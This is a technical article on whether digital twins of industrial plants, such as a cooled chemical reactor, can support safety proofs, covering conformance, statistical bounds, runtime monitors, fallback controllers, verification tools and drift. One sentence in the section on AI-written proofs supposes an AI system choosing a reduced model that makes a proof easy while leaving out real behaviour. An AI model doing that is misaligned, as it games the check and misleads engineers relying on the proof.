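| Relation | What the model must reproduce | A specification that carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Reachset conformance | Each reading separately, at its own time step | The tank never exceeds 110 °C |
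| Trace conformance | The whole sequence of readings in a single run | After exceeding 90 °C, the tank is back below 85 °C within ten minutes |
| Simulation conformance | The readings and the underlying states in a single run | Unreacted feed never exceeds a set amount |

The difference between the relations can be large. In tests on a simulated pendulum, models fitted for reachset conformance covered about 99 per cent of new runs when Lützow and colleagues checked each reading separately, but could not reproduce any of those runs from start to finish.

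Simulation conformance requires measurements of the state, but the reactor has no instrument for measuring concentration. So its engineers can't use plant records to check whether a limit on unreacted feed proved for the twin also holds for the reactor.

### Fitting the error bounds to records

Matthias Althoff's group at the Technical University of Munich has developed much of the work on building conformant models from data. Engineers start with an ordinary model and add uncertain terms where they expect it to be wrong, such as the heat transfer or the sensor readings. They then look for the smallest bounds $\alpha$ on those terms that make every recorded reading reachable:

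$$\min_{\alpha \ge 0}\ \gamma^{\top}\alpha \quad\text{subject to}\quad y_k^{(m)} \in Y_k^{(m)}(\alpha) \ \text{ for every step } k \text{ and run } m$$

$Y_k^{(m)}(\alpha)$ is the set of readings that the model allows at step $k$ of run $m$, and $\gamma$ measures how much each bound enlarges those sets. With suitable approximations, this is a linear program, which a computer can solve quickly.

In *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026) tried the method on a car brake. They recorded eight runs on a test bench at different temperatures and with dry, wet and corroded discs. A single-valued model fitted jointly to six of the runs had a mean-square error in pressure roughly 8 to 17 times that of models fitted to one run each. After they added error bounds to the joint model, though,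 its reachable sets enclosed all six runs and the two they had held back.

Such a fit is weak evidence that the equations are right, because if the model has an error term in every reading, large enough bounds will fit any data. The leak of 0.4 kg per minute that data reconciliation hid would only widen the bounds. The useful information is how wide the bounds have to be and whether the safety proof still works with them.

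An engineer can also work backwards from the safety limit to find the largest disturbance for which the proof would hold. In the one-minute example, the tank can stray ten times as far as the largest disturbance. If the same rule held up to 110 °C, the proof would hold for disturbances of almost 3 °C, six times the assumed bound. The real margin would be smaller because the reaction speeds up as the tank warms. Still, a wide margin between the recorded disturbances and those that would invalidate the proof is better evidence of safety than a narrow one.

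Engineers can also fit a model to each part of a plant separately. In the brake study, Lützow and colleagues prove that if every subsystem's model is reachset-conformant, so is the model made by joining them in series, in parallel or in a feedback loop. The joined model usually allows more behaviors than a model fitted to the whole system would.

### What the records leave open

A single plant reading outside the twin's reachable set disproves conformance, but any number of readings inside it cannot prove conformance, because the plant can produce infinitely many histories and the next one may fall outside.

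With further assumptions, the records do support a statement about probability. If engineers fit $d$ bounds to $n$ runs, a new run will conform with an average probability of at least

$$1 - \frac{d}{n+1}$$

For the brake, with six bounds and six runs, the formula guarantees only a one-in-seven chance. When the researchers joined separate models of the brake's hydraulics and friction, they had 21 bounds and eight runs, so the formula gives a negative number, which guarantees nothing. They acknowledge that a useful guarantee would need far more runs.

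A stronger version of the bound holds with a stated confidence. For a pendulum model with five bounds, Lützow and colleagues calculate that 500 runs are enough to show that a new run has at least a 95 per cent chance of conforming. Raising that chance to 98 per cent takes about 1,160 runs. At the same confidence, their formula would require about 23 million runs to reduce the chance of a non-conforming run to one in a million.

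These figures assume that the recorded runs are independent samples from the conditions in which engineers will use the model. Consecutive hours at a steady plant are far from independent. A new controller also changes the conditions. The brake researchers doubled one gain in the pressure controller and recorded another run. For part of that run, the pressure rose faster than the old model allowed. To cover the new run, the fitting procedure raised one error bound from 1.30 to 1.71 and another from 0.27 to 0.73. The researchers state that after such a change no statistical guarantee is available until there are enough new measurements.

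This is a serious difficulty for an AI controller, because the plant's records come from the controller it is meant to replace. The problem recurs if the AI system keeps learning. Delgrange (2026) points out in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* that current estimates of a model's error often assume a fixed distribution of data, an assumption that fails as the agent's behaviour changes.

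### A small chance of error at every step

Dalrymple and colleagues give a bound of $(1-\epsilon)^n$, where $\epsilon$ is the chance of a modelling error at each step and $n$ is the number of steps. If $\epsilon$ is one in a million, the bound is about $2 \times 10^{-14}$ after a year of one-second steps. A 99 per cent guarantee over the same year requires an $\epsilon$ of about $3 \times 10^{-10}$.

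The problem remains even if errors are not independent. The chance of at least one error in $n$ steps is still at most $n\epsilon$, and keeping $n\epsilon$ at 1 per cent requires almost the same $\epsilon$ as under independence. The bound is pessimistic if errors cluster, since a model that is wrong for a whole afternoon makes thousands of errors in a single incident.

The evidence for an $\epsilon$ that small has to come from physics, because engineers can't establish it by counting errors. To be 95 per cent confident of it, they would need about ten billion independent steps without an error, or some 300 years of readings at one per second. Physics sets limits on what the plant can do. For example, a pump can't deliver more than its maximum flow, and a tank can't release more heat than its contents hold. If engineers make $W$ wide enough to include everything within such limits, they can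 justify a tiny $\epsilon$, but the controller must then be safe against everything in the wider $W$.

### Measuring the gap on hardware

Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022), in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, measured how far the movement of real robots differed from the predictions of a simple model. They used small wheeled robots in the Robotarium, a laboratory at Georgia Tech, and a four-legged robot. They sent a robot to a random position, gave it a random command and compared its movement with the model's prediction. They took the largest error in $N$ such samples as the gap. If the samples are independent, then with confidence $1-(1-\epsilon)^N$ the error in a new sample exceeds that gap with probability at most $\epsilon$. For the wheeled robots, 600 samples gave an $\epsilon$ of 0.5 per cent at 95 per cent confidence.

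They then added random errors of up to that size to the model and adjusted their controllers until at least 99 per cent of simulated runs were safe, again at 95 per cent confidence. Without further tuning, the controllers succeeded in all 40 randomised tests on the real wheeled robots and all ten on the real four-legged robot.

These results are encouraging, but they are much better than the guarantee. A simulated run could last 200 steps, and with an $\epsilon$ of 0.5 per cent per step, the model is guaranteed only about a 37 per cent chance of staying right throughout. The 40 successes are also consistent with a failure rate of up to about 7 per cent.

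The simulated errors were also random at each step, whereas a twin's errors often point in the same direction. Over ten minutes, random errors of up to 0.01 °C per second mostly cancel and typically add up to about 0.14 °C, but they can add up to as much as 6 °C if they all point the same way. A proof that allowed every sequence of errors within the gap would cover both cases, but a test with random errors covers only the case where they mostly cancel.

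*Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap, 2026) lets the gap vary with the state and the command, so that a model can have tight bounds where it is good and loose ones where it is poor. The paper also shows that leaving randomness out of the gap can lead to collisions. A wheeled robot's controller that relied on an earlier gap of that kind hit obstacles in 44 of 1,000 runs in a more detailed simulator. The new method bounds the difference between the simple model's prediction and the detailed simulator's average next state. It samples states throughout the allowed region and assumes a limit on how quickly the error can change between them, so the bound also covers states that the robot rarely visits.

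But their gap is between two models. In a plant, this method could connect a fast twin to a slow, detailed simulation, but the gap between the simulation and the real plant would remain. Measuring that gap with either method would mean starting the real reactor from states throughout its range, including those near runaway.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a more general way to turn past errors into a guarantee. Engineers collect $n$ errors that weren't used to fit the model, sort them, and take the one at position $(1-\alpha)(n+1)$, rounded up. With 99 errors and $\alpha$ at 10 per cent, that is the 90th smallest, and a new error will be no larger than this with probability at least 90 per cent. The proof assumes only exchangeability, meaning that the order of the errors carries no information, so the new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking.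 *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) notes that the method needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution, which makes it popular for systems with learned parts.

In its basic form, the 90 per cent guarantee is an average over many possible calibration sets. *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (2026) distinguishes this from a guarantee that holds, with a stated confidence, for the set the engineers have. An operator with one plant and one set of records needs the second kind. Lützow and colleagues used a simulated drone to compare their method with two others that used conformal calibration. Those two roughly achieved their promised average coverage, but coverage fell below 90 per cent in up to 12 of 50 repetitions for one and up to 16 for the other.

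Exchangeability fails when the calibration errors come from a simulation and the new ones from reality. Spacecraft engineers face this problem when they estimate another craft's position and orientation from camera images, because they have reliable labels only for synthetic images. *Unreasonable Confidence from Simulator Misspecification* (2026) reports that error regions calibrated to cover 90 per cent of synthetic cases would have had to be 1.2 to 13 times as large to cover 90 per cent of real ones. *Domain-Aware Conformal Prediction for Trustworthy Spacecraft Pose Estimation under Sim-to-Real Shift* (2026) explains that the regions still look plausible after such a failure, and nothing in the output shows that the guarantee no longer holds.

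Plant engineers have an advantage over spacecraft engineers, because they can measure the twin's real errors all day by comparing its predictions with sensor readings. But these readings come from normal running. For a runaway, plant engineers have only simulated cases, as spacecraft engineers do.

Jang, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *DEPLOY-RL*, use conformal methods to decide whether to deploy an AI controller. They train a program to predict how likely a controller is to fail, and use 500 other controllers to measure how far the program underestimates the risk. It then approves a controller, rejects it or abstains. If it abstains, a conventional controller runs the process. In tests on a papermaking twin and on the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulated chemical plant, 4.4 per cent of the approved controllers were unsafe, compared with 8.6 per cent for the best alternative method.

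The formal guarantee is that the chance of approving an unsafe controller is at most 10 per cent. It assumes the new controller comes from the same pool as the 500, which would not be true of one engineers had picked for its unusually good results. "Unsafe" here means unsafe in the simulation. The researchers compared the papermaking twin with held-out production records, including its response to sudden changes, but the guarantee doesn't cover any remaining difference between the twin and the mill.

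### Checking the model while the plant runs

Because nobody can establish conformance in advance, some methods check it during operation. ModelPlex, which Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer published in 2014, derives the checks from the model used in the proof. Engineers use a theorem prover to show that the model of the controller and plant is safe. ModelPlex then turns the model into a formula that is true of two successive measurements only if the model allows a move from the first to the second. A machine-checked proof links the formula to the model, so engineers don't have to choose alarm thresholds by judgement.

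For the one-minute reactor model, the formula would be

$$|d_{k+1} - 0.9\,d_k| \le 0.5$$

If the tank goes from 82.0 to 82.6 °C, the left side of the formula is 0.8 and the monitor raises an alarm, although 82.6 °C is far from dangerous. As long as the formula has held at every step, the induction that proves the set invariant also applies to the real tank, so the tank has stayed between 75 and 85 °C. ModelPlex can also check a command before it reaches the valves and add a margin for what might go wrong before the next check.

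The guarantee covers the steps the monitor has already checked, and it assumes the measurements are right. A thermometer stuck at 80 °C would keep satisfying the formula while the tank heated up. The monitor also cannot check the concentration itself, only whether some amount of unreacted feed would explain the temperatures.

Models that assign probabilities need a different check, because an unlikely reading does not prove the model wrong. In *Alignment Monitoring*, Henzinger, Kueffner and colleagues (2025) score each of the model's predictions against the next observed state. Their monitor reports a range for the model's average score so far, and with high probability the range is correct throughout the run. It takes about 260 microseconds per step even when the model has a million possible next states. They caution that, without assumptions about the system, a good record is little guide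 to the future. One terrible prediction also hardly changes the average of a year of good scores, so they let users give more weight to the transitions that matter most for safety.

### Switching to a fallback controller

An alarm is useful only if something safe can happen next. In the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, a complex controller runs the plant while a simple, trusted one stands by. Engineers find a set $I$ that is invariant under the simple controller. At each step, a switch lets the complex controller's command $u$ through only if

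$$f(x, u, \theta) + w \in I \quad \text{for every } \theta \in \Theta \text{ and } w \in W$$

Otherwise the simple controller takes over, and it can keep the plant in $I$ because the plant is still there. The complex controller needs no proof of its own. Even if it is a neural network that nobody understands, the combination is still safe in the model.

This means the twin has to be accurate only about the effect of any command over one step and about the plant's behavior under the simple controller, not about everything an AI controller might cause over months. For the reactor, the simple controller might close the feed valve and open the cooling valve fully. Engineers can test this controller on the real plant in mild conditions, and they can model the plant under it more crudely, with wider error bounds.

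They still need that model, because $I$ depends on how fast the reaction heats the tank and how well the jacket cools it. If scale has reduced the jacket's cooling, the set of states from which full cooling can actually save the tank is smaller than $I$, and the switch may act too late. A ModelPlex monitor might detect the mismatch first, but only if it shows up in normal running. The simple controller also uses the same valves as the complex one, and often the same thermometers.

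Statistical tests can cover the complex controller, the switch and the fallback together. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) gives a formula for a policy that switches in this way. If 1,000 independent trials all stay safe, one can be 95 per cent confident that at least 99.7 per cent of such trials would stay safe. The starting states have to come from the distribution the controller will meet in use. Engineers couldn't run the dangerous trials on a real chemical plant, so they would have to run them in the twin.

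The reactor's safety instrumented system doesn't use the twin while it runs. But engineers chose its temperature limit using an estimate of how much further the tank would heat after the feed stopped, and that estimate also came from a model.

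## Can verification tools handle a twin of a whole facility?

The reactor's heat balance is a one-line equation that a verifier can analyze directly, but an industrial twin is usually a large simulation program. It might divide the tank into a million small cells and compute how liquid flows between them, look up the heat of reaction in a table of laboratory values, and call a pump model that the manufacturer supplies only as compiled code.

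A proof needs equations with a defined meaning, and a program like this doesn't readily supply them. The table has entries only for certain temperatures, so the values in between depend on how the program interpolates. The flow solver repeats its calculation until the error falls below a tolerance, so its answer depends on that tolerance and on the time step. Only the manufacturer can read the pump's equations. Ernst et al. (2019), in *ARCH-COMP 2019*, describe a similar difficulty with Simulink, a popular program for building simulations out of blocks. Simulink models are complex and their semantics are unclear, so many analysis tools treat them as black boxes and observe only their inputs and outputs.

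### The reduced-model gap

Engineers who want a proof therefore usually write a simpler model and verify that. If $B_{red}$ is the set of histories that the reduced model allows, the safety argument becomes

$$B_{plant} \subseteq B_{twin} \subseteq B_{red} \subseteq S$$

The verifier proves only the last inclusion. Engineers have to justify the middle one separately, and simplifying the model can easily break it. For example, many tools work best with linear equations, so an engineer might replace the reactor's exponential reaction rate with its tangent at 80 °C. If $E/R$ is 10,000 kelvin, the twin's reaction runs 9.2 times as fast at 110 °C as at 80 °C, but the linear model's runs only 3.4 times as fast. A proof about the linear model would therefore apply to a reactor whose reaction speeds up much less as it heats.

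One remedy is to bound the error that simplification introduces and add that bound to the result. *Neural Network-assisted Interval Reachability for Systems with Control Barrier Function-Based Safe Controllers* (2025) does this for a controller that solves an optimisation problem at every step. The method replaces the controller with a neural network, computes reachable sets for the simplified system, and enlarges each set by a bound on how far the two systems' states can differ. The same idea works for a simplified plant. If the reduced model's temperature is always within 2 °C of the twin's, and the twin's is always within 3 °C of the tank's, the verifier has to show that the reduced model stays below 105 °C. But if engineers obtained the 2 °C bound by comparing a sample of runs, it holds only with some probability.

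They could also leave out the twin and compare the reduced model directly with the plant. This is probably better for normal running, because it leaves only the gap between the reduced model and the plant. Near runaway there are no plant records to compare with, so they have to use the twin instead. Then two gaps matter, one between the reduced model and the twin and one between the twin and the plant.

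A reduced model can leave out some details. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) replaces a camera with a learned substitute that has to match the real one only in what the controller responds to, not in every pixel. A reduced model of a reactor could similarly omit the swirl of liquid in the tank if neither the controller nor the specification depends on it.

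### Checking logic and messages

Model checking is the most thorough method for the parts of a facility that have a finite number of states, such as interlocks, alarm sequences and communication rules. It checks the requirement in every state that a finite model can reach. Engineers first have to round continuous quantities to a handful of values.

In *Formal Verification of Digital Twins with the Temporal Logic of Actions*, Huang, Topcu and colleagues applied model checking to the twin of an uncrewed aircraft. The twin estimates the aircraft's structural health from wireless sensors and commands either cautious or aggressive manoeuvres. Messages can arrive late or in the wrong order even when every component works properly. The researchers modelled each channel as a queue from which any waiting message might arrive next, and the model checker tried every order.

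This exposed an error in an early version. The aircraft could execute a command no newer than the one it had just carried out, because nothing checked timestamps on arrival. The researchers added that check. In the reactor, the same mistake could let a delayed command to close the cooling valve override a newer command to open it.

The search took a long time for such a small model. With two sensors, three levels of structural health and short message delays, the model had 12.6 million distinct states, and the check took 15 hours on a machine with 64 cores. Adding a third sensor raised that to 48 hours. When the researchers split one step of the model into two, the number of states fell to 1.2 million and the time to two hours, even though the split ought to have added states. The time needed therefore depends heavily on how engineers write the model. The result covers only the exchange of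 messages, since Huang and colleagues assume that the physics model is correct.

A factory example uses a twin in a different role. In *Verified Synthesis of Optimal Safety Controllers for Human-Robot Collaboration*, Gleirscher, Calinescu and colleagues (2021) designed a safety controller for a work cell at a UK company, where an operator shares a workbench with a robot arm and a spot welder. They modelled the cell as a Markov decision process, which lists the possible situations, the actions available in each, and the probability of every outcome. Software then searched possible controllers for ones that kept people safe with little disruption to the work, and a probabilistic model checker verified them. For example, if the operator comes close to the welding spot while the machines are active, the controller must switch off the welder and stop the robot. Work may resume after the operator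 has left and someone has reset the cell.

The researchers translated the chosen controller into executable code. They ran randomised tests of the code in a twin of the cell because Covid restrictions limited their access to the real equipment. The proof was about the small Markov model, and the twin was used to test the code. Using both is sensible because tests in the twin may reveal translation errors, which the proof can't cover. However, both checks would miss an operator movement that is absent from both models. A follow-up, *Complete Test of Synthesised Safety Supervisors for Robots and Autonomous Systems* (2021), describes how to generate test suites that can show that the code is correct with respect to the verified design, under certain assumptions about the implementation.

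### Following the plant's equations

Temperatures and concentrations vary continuously, so no tool can list their values one by one. Reachability tools instead compute the sets $R_k$ from the previous section. The exact sets are usually too complicated to store, so the tools enclose them in slightly larger, simpler shapes. The proof remains valid because these shapes contain all the true states, but the excess can grow until the computed set overlaps the unsafe region even though the plant never enters it.

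Suppose the reactor starts within 1 °C of its target and the controller removes a tenth of the deviation every minute, with no disturbances. After 20 minutes the tank is within 0.12 °C of the target. A crude tool might first bound the controller's correction, which is at most 0.1 °C in either direction in the first minute, and then add it to the temperature. This ignores that the correction always opposes the deviation, so the computed range grows by a tenth every minute instead of shrinking. After 20 minutes it extends 6.7 °C either side of the target. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) reports that early tools for neural controllers often had large over-approximation errors, and much of the later work has gone into reducing them.

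The best public record of what the tools can do is an annual friendly competition at the workshop on Applied Verification for Continuous and Hybrid Systems (ARCH). The results for linear equations are impressive. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Althoff, Carraro and colleagues, 2026) describes a model of heat spreading through a block, with one variable for each point on a grid. The tool CORA handled 125,000 variables in 20 minutes, but neither of the two participating tools managed the version with a million. CORA also solved a randomly generated problem with 5,000 variables in 27 seconds, without any tuning by experts. However, the heated block has no controller and no chemistry, and the equations for a facility full of reactions are far from linear.

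The tools can handle much less when a neural network controls a nonlinear plant. In *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) tried four tools on 12 benchmarks. The table shows some of the results.

| Benchmark | State variables | Period covered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car keeping its distance | 6 | 5 s | All four tools verified it, in 0.1 to 3.2 s |
| Quadrotor climbing to a set height | 12 | 5 s | CORA took 33 s and CROWN-Reach 58 min; JuliaReach could verify only a much smaller set of starting states |
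| Robot avoiding an obstacle, ordinary training | 4 | 6 s | CORA took 412 s and CROWN-Reach 135 s; JuliaReach failed |
| Same robot, trained to tolerate uncertainty | 4 | 6 s | CORA took 2.3 s and CROWN-Reach 22 s; JuliaReach and immrax also succeeded |
| Cart balancing a pole | 4 | 10 s | CORA verified a reduced set of starting states |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 s | No tool verified the full problem |

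None of the networks had more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers. The tools could solve essentially the same problems as in 2025, although JuliaReach became several times faster on some of them. In the docking problem, simulations suggest that the controller is safe, but the set CORA computes grows until it is useless. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to the nonlinear safety limit, which ties the permitted speed to the distance. They suspect that the cart is difficult because its controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so the excess can build up over many steps.

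The number of variables matters because tools often reduce the excess by dividing the starting states into smaller boxes. CROWN-Reach needed 1,024 boxes for the quadrotor. Halving the range of each of 12 variables makes 4,096 boxes, and halving each of 100 makes about $10^{30}$. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) combines the usual forward calculation with a backward one, which improves performance but doesn't remove this growth.

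Small modelling choices can also change whether a controller passes verification. Three tools verified a controller for a single pendulum, but a fourth, immrax, found a violation. The first three used a model in which the controller updates its command every 0.05 seconds, while immrax used one in which the command changes continuously. Each result can be correct for its own model. A reduced model of a reactor would therefore need to include the controller's actual timing as well as the tank's chemistry.

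A single cooled reactor has only a few state variables, so verification tools may be able to handle a small neural controller for it over short periods. They cannot handle a whole facility with hundreds of interacting loops as one problem. Engineers could divide the facility into units and treat whatever arrives from neighbouring units as a disturbance within agreed limits. The reactor's proof might assume that its feed arrives between 15 and 25 °C, and the proof for the heat exchanger upstream would have to guarantee this. The drawback is that each unit must tolerate every combination of inputs within the limits, including many that the real facility would never produce.

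A controller built on a large language model would be far too big for any of these tools to verify. It would have to run in a Simplex arrangement, with a fallback controller simple enough that they can verify it.

### Certificates

A certificate can prove safety without following the plant step by step. A barrier function $b$ assigns a number to every state so that

$$b(x) \le 0 \ \text{on } X_0, \qquad b(x) > 0 \ \text{on } U, \qquad b(x) \le 0 \ \Rightarrow\ b(x') \le 0 \ \text{for every } x' \in F(x)$$

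The states where $b$ is zero or less then form an invariant set. For the one-minute reactor with disturbances of up to 0.5 °C, $b = |d| - 5$ works. A Lyapunov function is a related certificate that decreases as the plant moves towards its target, which proves that the plant settles there.

People used to design such functions by hand. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) describes a growing body of work in which researchers train a neural network as the certificate, often together with the controller. If a verifier then checks the three conditions, a badly trained certificate will fail rather than produce a false proof. The conditions involve only one step at a time, so errors don't accumulate over a long run. But the verifier has to establish them for every state in a region, and this takes too much computation for complex systems.

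The paper proposes checking the certificate during operation, without access to the controller. This reduces the work, but engineers may then learn that the certificate fails for some state only when the plant is approaching it. A fallback controller must still be able to keep the plant safe from that point.

### Testing the twin itself

Simulation has one large advantage over all these methods, which is that engineers can run the full twin and don't need a reduced model. In exchange, they get a statement about probability. If each run fails with probability $p$, the chance of seeing no failure in $N$ independent runs is $(1-p)^N$. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives the 95 per cent upper bound

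$$p \le 1 - 0.05^{1/N} \approx \frac{3}{N}$$

A bound of one in a million therefore takes three million runs, and a detailed simulation can take hours. At one hour per run, a thousand computers would need about four months.

Statistical model checking automates such calculations. Gunasekaran and Haverkort used UPPAAL, a model checker for systems in which timing matters, to apply both this method and exhaustive checking to the twin of their self-driving truck. The exhaustive search covered 1.4 million states in seven and a half minutes and found no deadlocks, in which programs wait for each other forever. A check that every simulation eventually ends ran out of memory. For three other requirements, 100 statistical runs gave a lower bound of 96.4 per cent on the probability of success, which agrees with the two-sided version of the formula above. That version is slightly stricter than $3/N$.

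The two methods gave different answers on whether one exchange of messages always follows another. The exhaustive check, which used an average for each delay, found that it might not. The statistical check, which drew delays from measured distributions, estimated the probability at 99.8 per cent or more. Gunasekaran and Haverkort trust the statistical result more because its delays were realistic. They may be right, but 99.8 per cent still allows for the rare failures that an exhaustive search is good at finding.

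The $3/N$ bound also depends on how engineers choose the runs. *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) compares tools that search for inputs that make a simulated system violate a requirement. In one benchmark, a car with an automatic gearbox must stay below a speed of 120 for the first 20 seconds. Random pedal movements never broke the limit in ten trials of up to 1,500 simulations. The tool CRLFal, which uses reinforcement learning and searched a narrower class of inputs, broke it in all ten of its trials, after an average of 31 simulations. If all 15,000 random runs stayed below the limit, the bound on the failure rate would be one in 5,000. That bound would be correct for random driving, but it would not apply to a controller that had learned to drive the car towards the limit.

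Searching for failures also works better with a reduced model than proving safety does. ARIsTEO, another tool in the competition, builds a fast approximation of a slow simulation and searches it for failures. It then reruns each apparent failure on the original simulation and, if the failure doesn't recur, uses the result to improve the approximation. An error in the approximation can therefore waste time or hide a failure, but it can't produce a false report of one. If the approximation appears safe, however, no single run of the original can confirm that the original is safe too.

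Engineers can also detect some of a twin's errors without data from the plant. Naeem and Seceleanu (2025), in *Contract-based Verification of Digital Twins*, examined a neural network that serves as the twin of a wood-fired burner and boiler. They wrote 14 contracts, each pairing an assumption with a guarantee. One requires the boiler's temperature to rise and fall with the burner's while the burner is below the boiling point. They ran the twin on a range of inputs and used UPPAAL to check its predictions against the contracts.

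They found three violations. In one, the burner cooled but the predicted boiler temperature did not change. In another, noise in the twin's output led to a request for wood when there was already enough. In the third, noise set off a low-water alarm and shut down the burner although there was plenty of water. UPPAAL searched the contract models exhaustively, but the predictions came from selected simulations, so the network was tested on some inputs rather than proved correct for all of them. This kind of testing could still be very useful for the reactor. Nobody has records of a runaway in that tank, but engineers know that less cooling can't make it colder, and they can check whether a learned twin's predictions are consistent with this at 110 °C.

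All of these tests concern the twin alone, so even three million clean runs are no evidence that it matches the plant.

### Proofs written by AI

AI systems became much better at writing proofs during 2026. They solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades, and wrote some of the proofs in a form that a proof checker, a program that tests every step, can verify. This should make much of the work above easier. An AI system could turn a twin's documented equations into a formal model, suggest a barrier function, or prove that a reduced model allows every behavior the equations allow. It might also find a short general argument where a model checker now has to visit millions of states. Engineers wouldn't have to trust the AI system, because the proof checker would reject a faulty step.

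*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends a similar division of labour, with verification concentrated on things that have explicit specifications and independent checks, such as symbolic world models, contracts and generated software. People would still have to read the formal statement, because a proof checker can't check whether it describes the right twin. If an AI system also writes the reduced model, it may choose one that makes the proof easy, such as the tangent that leaves out most of the reaction's acceleration.

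Faster proofs could also help with a twin that changes, because engineers could repeat the proof after every recalibration. But faster proofs wouldn't make the twin more accurate, because reasoning about equations can't reveal how much scale has built up on a jacket.

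## How does a twin drift from its plant, and is the drift noticed in time?

A twin can match its plant well on the day engineers calibrate it and badly a few months later. The plant or a sensor may have changed, or the plant may have moved into conditions that the twin never described well. The speed of drift varies widely, and few studies have measured it.

### Causes and rates

Fouling, wear and catalyst ageing are gradual but can still be hard to track. The French electricity company EDF is developing twins of the steam generators in its nuclear plants, where iron oxide slowly blocks the holes that water flows through. *Digital twin-based hybrid framework for steam generator clogging prognostics* (Jaber, Remy and colleagues, 2026) reports that clogging is not a major safety threat, but that the plant shows little sign of it until it is severe. Inspectors can measure clogging only during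 shutdowns, usually with a camera at the top support plate, so the twin has to run from one shutdown to the next without a direct measurement to correct it. EDF's simulation code can follow the deposits over 40 to 60 years. But when the researchers ran it with the full range of inputs that experts considered plausible, the forecasts varied too much to show when a generator would need cleaning.

Other plants change within months. In *Drift-Aware Digital-Twin Readiness for Two-Stage Reverse Osmosis*, Es Sellami, Taleb and colleagues (2026) fitted statistical models to 17 months of daily records from a plant that purifies drinking water with membranes. Tested on a random fifth of the records, one model explained 88 per cent of the variation in the flow of purified water and 83 per cent of the variation in its conductivity, a measure of the remaining salt. When they trained the model on the earlier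 records and tested it on the latest fifth, those figures fell to 4 and 12 per cent. On records from the following April and May, the model's predictions were less accurate than the period's average would have been.

The flow result looks worse than it is, because the typical error hardly changed between the first two tests (8.5 and 8.2 cubic metres per hour). The score probably fell mainly because the flow varied less in the later records. The conductivity result is more worrying, because the typical error more than tripled within six months of the end of the training data. It rose from 63 to 86 and then to 219 microsiemens per centimetre, at a plant where the median reading was 359. The researchers could not establish whether the membranes, the water or the way people ran the plant had changed.

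Instruments drift too. *Not all those who drift are lost* (2025), a study of networked sensors, defines sensor drift as a change in the sensor itself that makes it respond differently to the same conditions, and describes it as non-linear and unpredictable. Drift can also be fast. According to *Taum Sauk Upper Dam Breach* (Hendron, Ehasz and Paul, 2006), staff at an American reservoir corrected its water-level reading in late September 2005, and 11 weeks later the reading was 4.2 feet lower than another gauge's.

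Repairs and edits to control settings cause sudden drift. Emerson (2026), which sells control systems to power and water plants, says that operators and engineers regularly change these systems, causing the plant's configuration to drift from the twin. It offers a program that checks for such changes weekly, monthly or on demand. Emerson gives no figure for how often twins are out of date, and it has a commercial reason to emphasise the problem. Even with weekly checks, a proof could rely on outdated control settings for several days. Similar mismatches occur on electricity grids, where an inverter's settings may differ from those in the grid operator's model.

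A twin can also become wrong when the plant itself stays the same but is run differently. A new supplier's feed might react faster, or an AI controller might move the reactor from 80 °C to 88 °C because it is cheaper to run there, away from the data that support the twin. Simethy, Ortiz Arroyo and Durdevic (2026), in *Explainable Wastewater Digital Twins*, warn that a simulator with a low average error can systematically approve unsafe actions once the proposed controls depart from past operation. Rejecting everything outside the past range is not enough, because some unsafe proposals lie close to it.

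Their twin therefore checks its own results. It simulates each proposed action a second time, dividing the period at each change in the controls or the inflow, and withdraws its approval if the two results disagree. They tested the twin on records from two full-scale Danish treatment plants and on a standard simulation. The check caught 93 of the 187 cases in which the twin would have wrongly judged that an action would not cause a spike in nitrous oxide, a strong greenhouse gas. It missed the other 94, presumably because the twin was consistently wrong about them. Dividing the period without regard to changes in the controls or the inflow caught only 20 of the 187.

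### Tests on the residual

The simplest test for drift raises an alarm when the residual (measurement minus prediction) exceeds a threshold. The threshold has to be above the ordinary noise, so a small but persistent error can stay below it indefinitely. A cumulative-sum test (CUSUM) detects such errors by adding up the residuals:

$$g_k = \max(0,\ g_{k-1} + z_k - \nu), \qquad \text{alarm if } g_k > \tau$$

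Here $z_k$ is the residual divided by its usual standard deviation. Noise alone averages zero, so subtracting $\nu$ at every step pulls the sum back down, but an error larger than $\nu$ makes the sum climb. A second sum with the sign of $z_k$ reversed detects errors in the other direction.

The threshold $\tau$ determines the false-alarm rate. In a simulated food factory, *Stealthy Sensor Attacks on IoT-Enabled Model Predictive Control of Perishable-Goods Production* used a $\nu$ of 0.5, which suits errors of about one standard deviation, and chose $\tau$ so that only 1 per cent of ten-hour runs without an attack would raise an alarm. In one experiment this gave a $\tau$ of 8.5. In further runs the false-alarm rate was about 1.5 per cent, or about one false alarm every four weeks in a plant that runs continuously.

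### A worked example

A heated tank with a cooling jacket and no chemical reaction shows how a proof can fail before the alarm goes off. Let $x$ be the tank's temperature in degrees above that of the coolant. Each minute,

$$x_{k+1} = 0.9\,x_k + u_k + w_k, \qquad 0 \le u_k \le 6$$

The tank loses a tenth of its excess temperature, the heater adds $u$, and $w$ is a disturbance of up to 0.8 degrees in either direction. The temperature must never exceed 80. At 80 with full heating, the twin predicts $0.9 \times 80 + 6 = 78$ for the next minute, so the proof still holds if the real tank is up to 2 degrees hotter than predicted. The margin is larger at lower temperatures. Disturbances can account for 0.8 of the 2 degrees, leaving 1.2 for errors in the twin. The engineers set the alarm to go off when the residual exceeds 2, because that is the error the proof allows.

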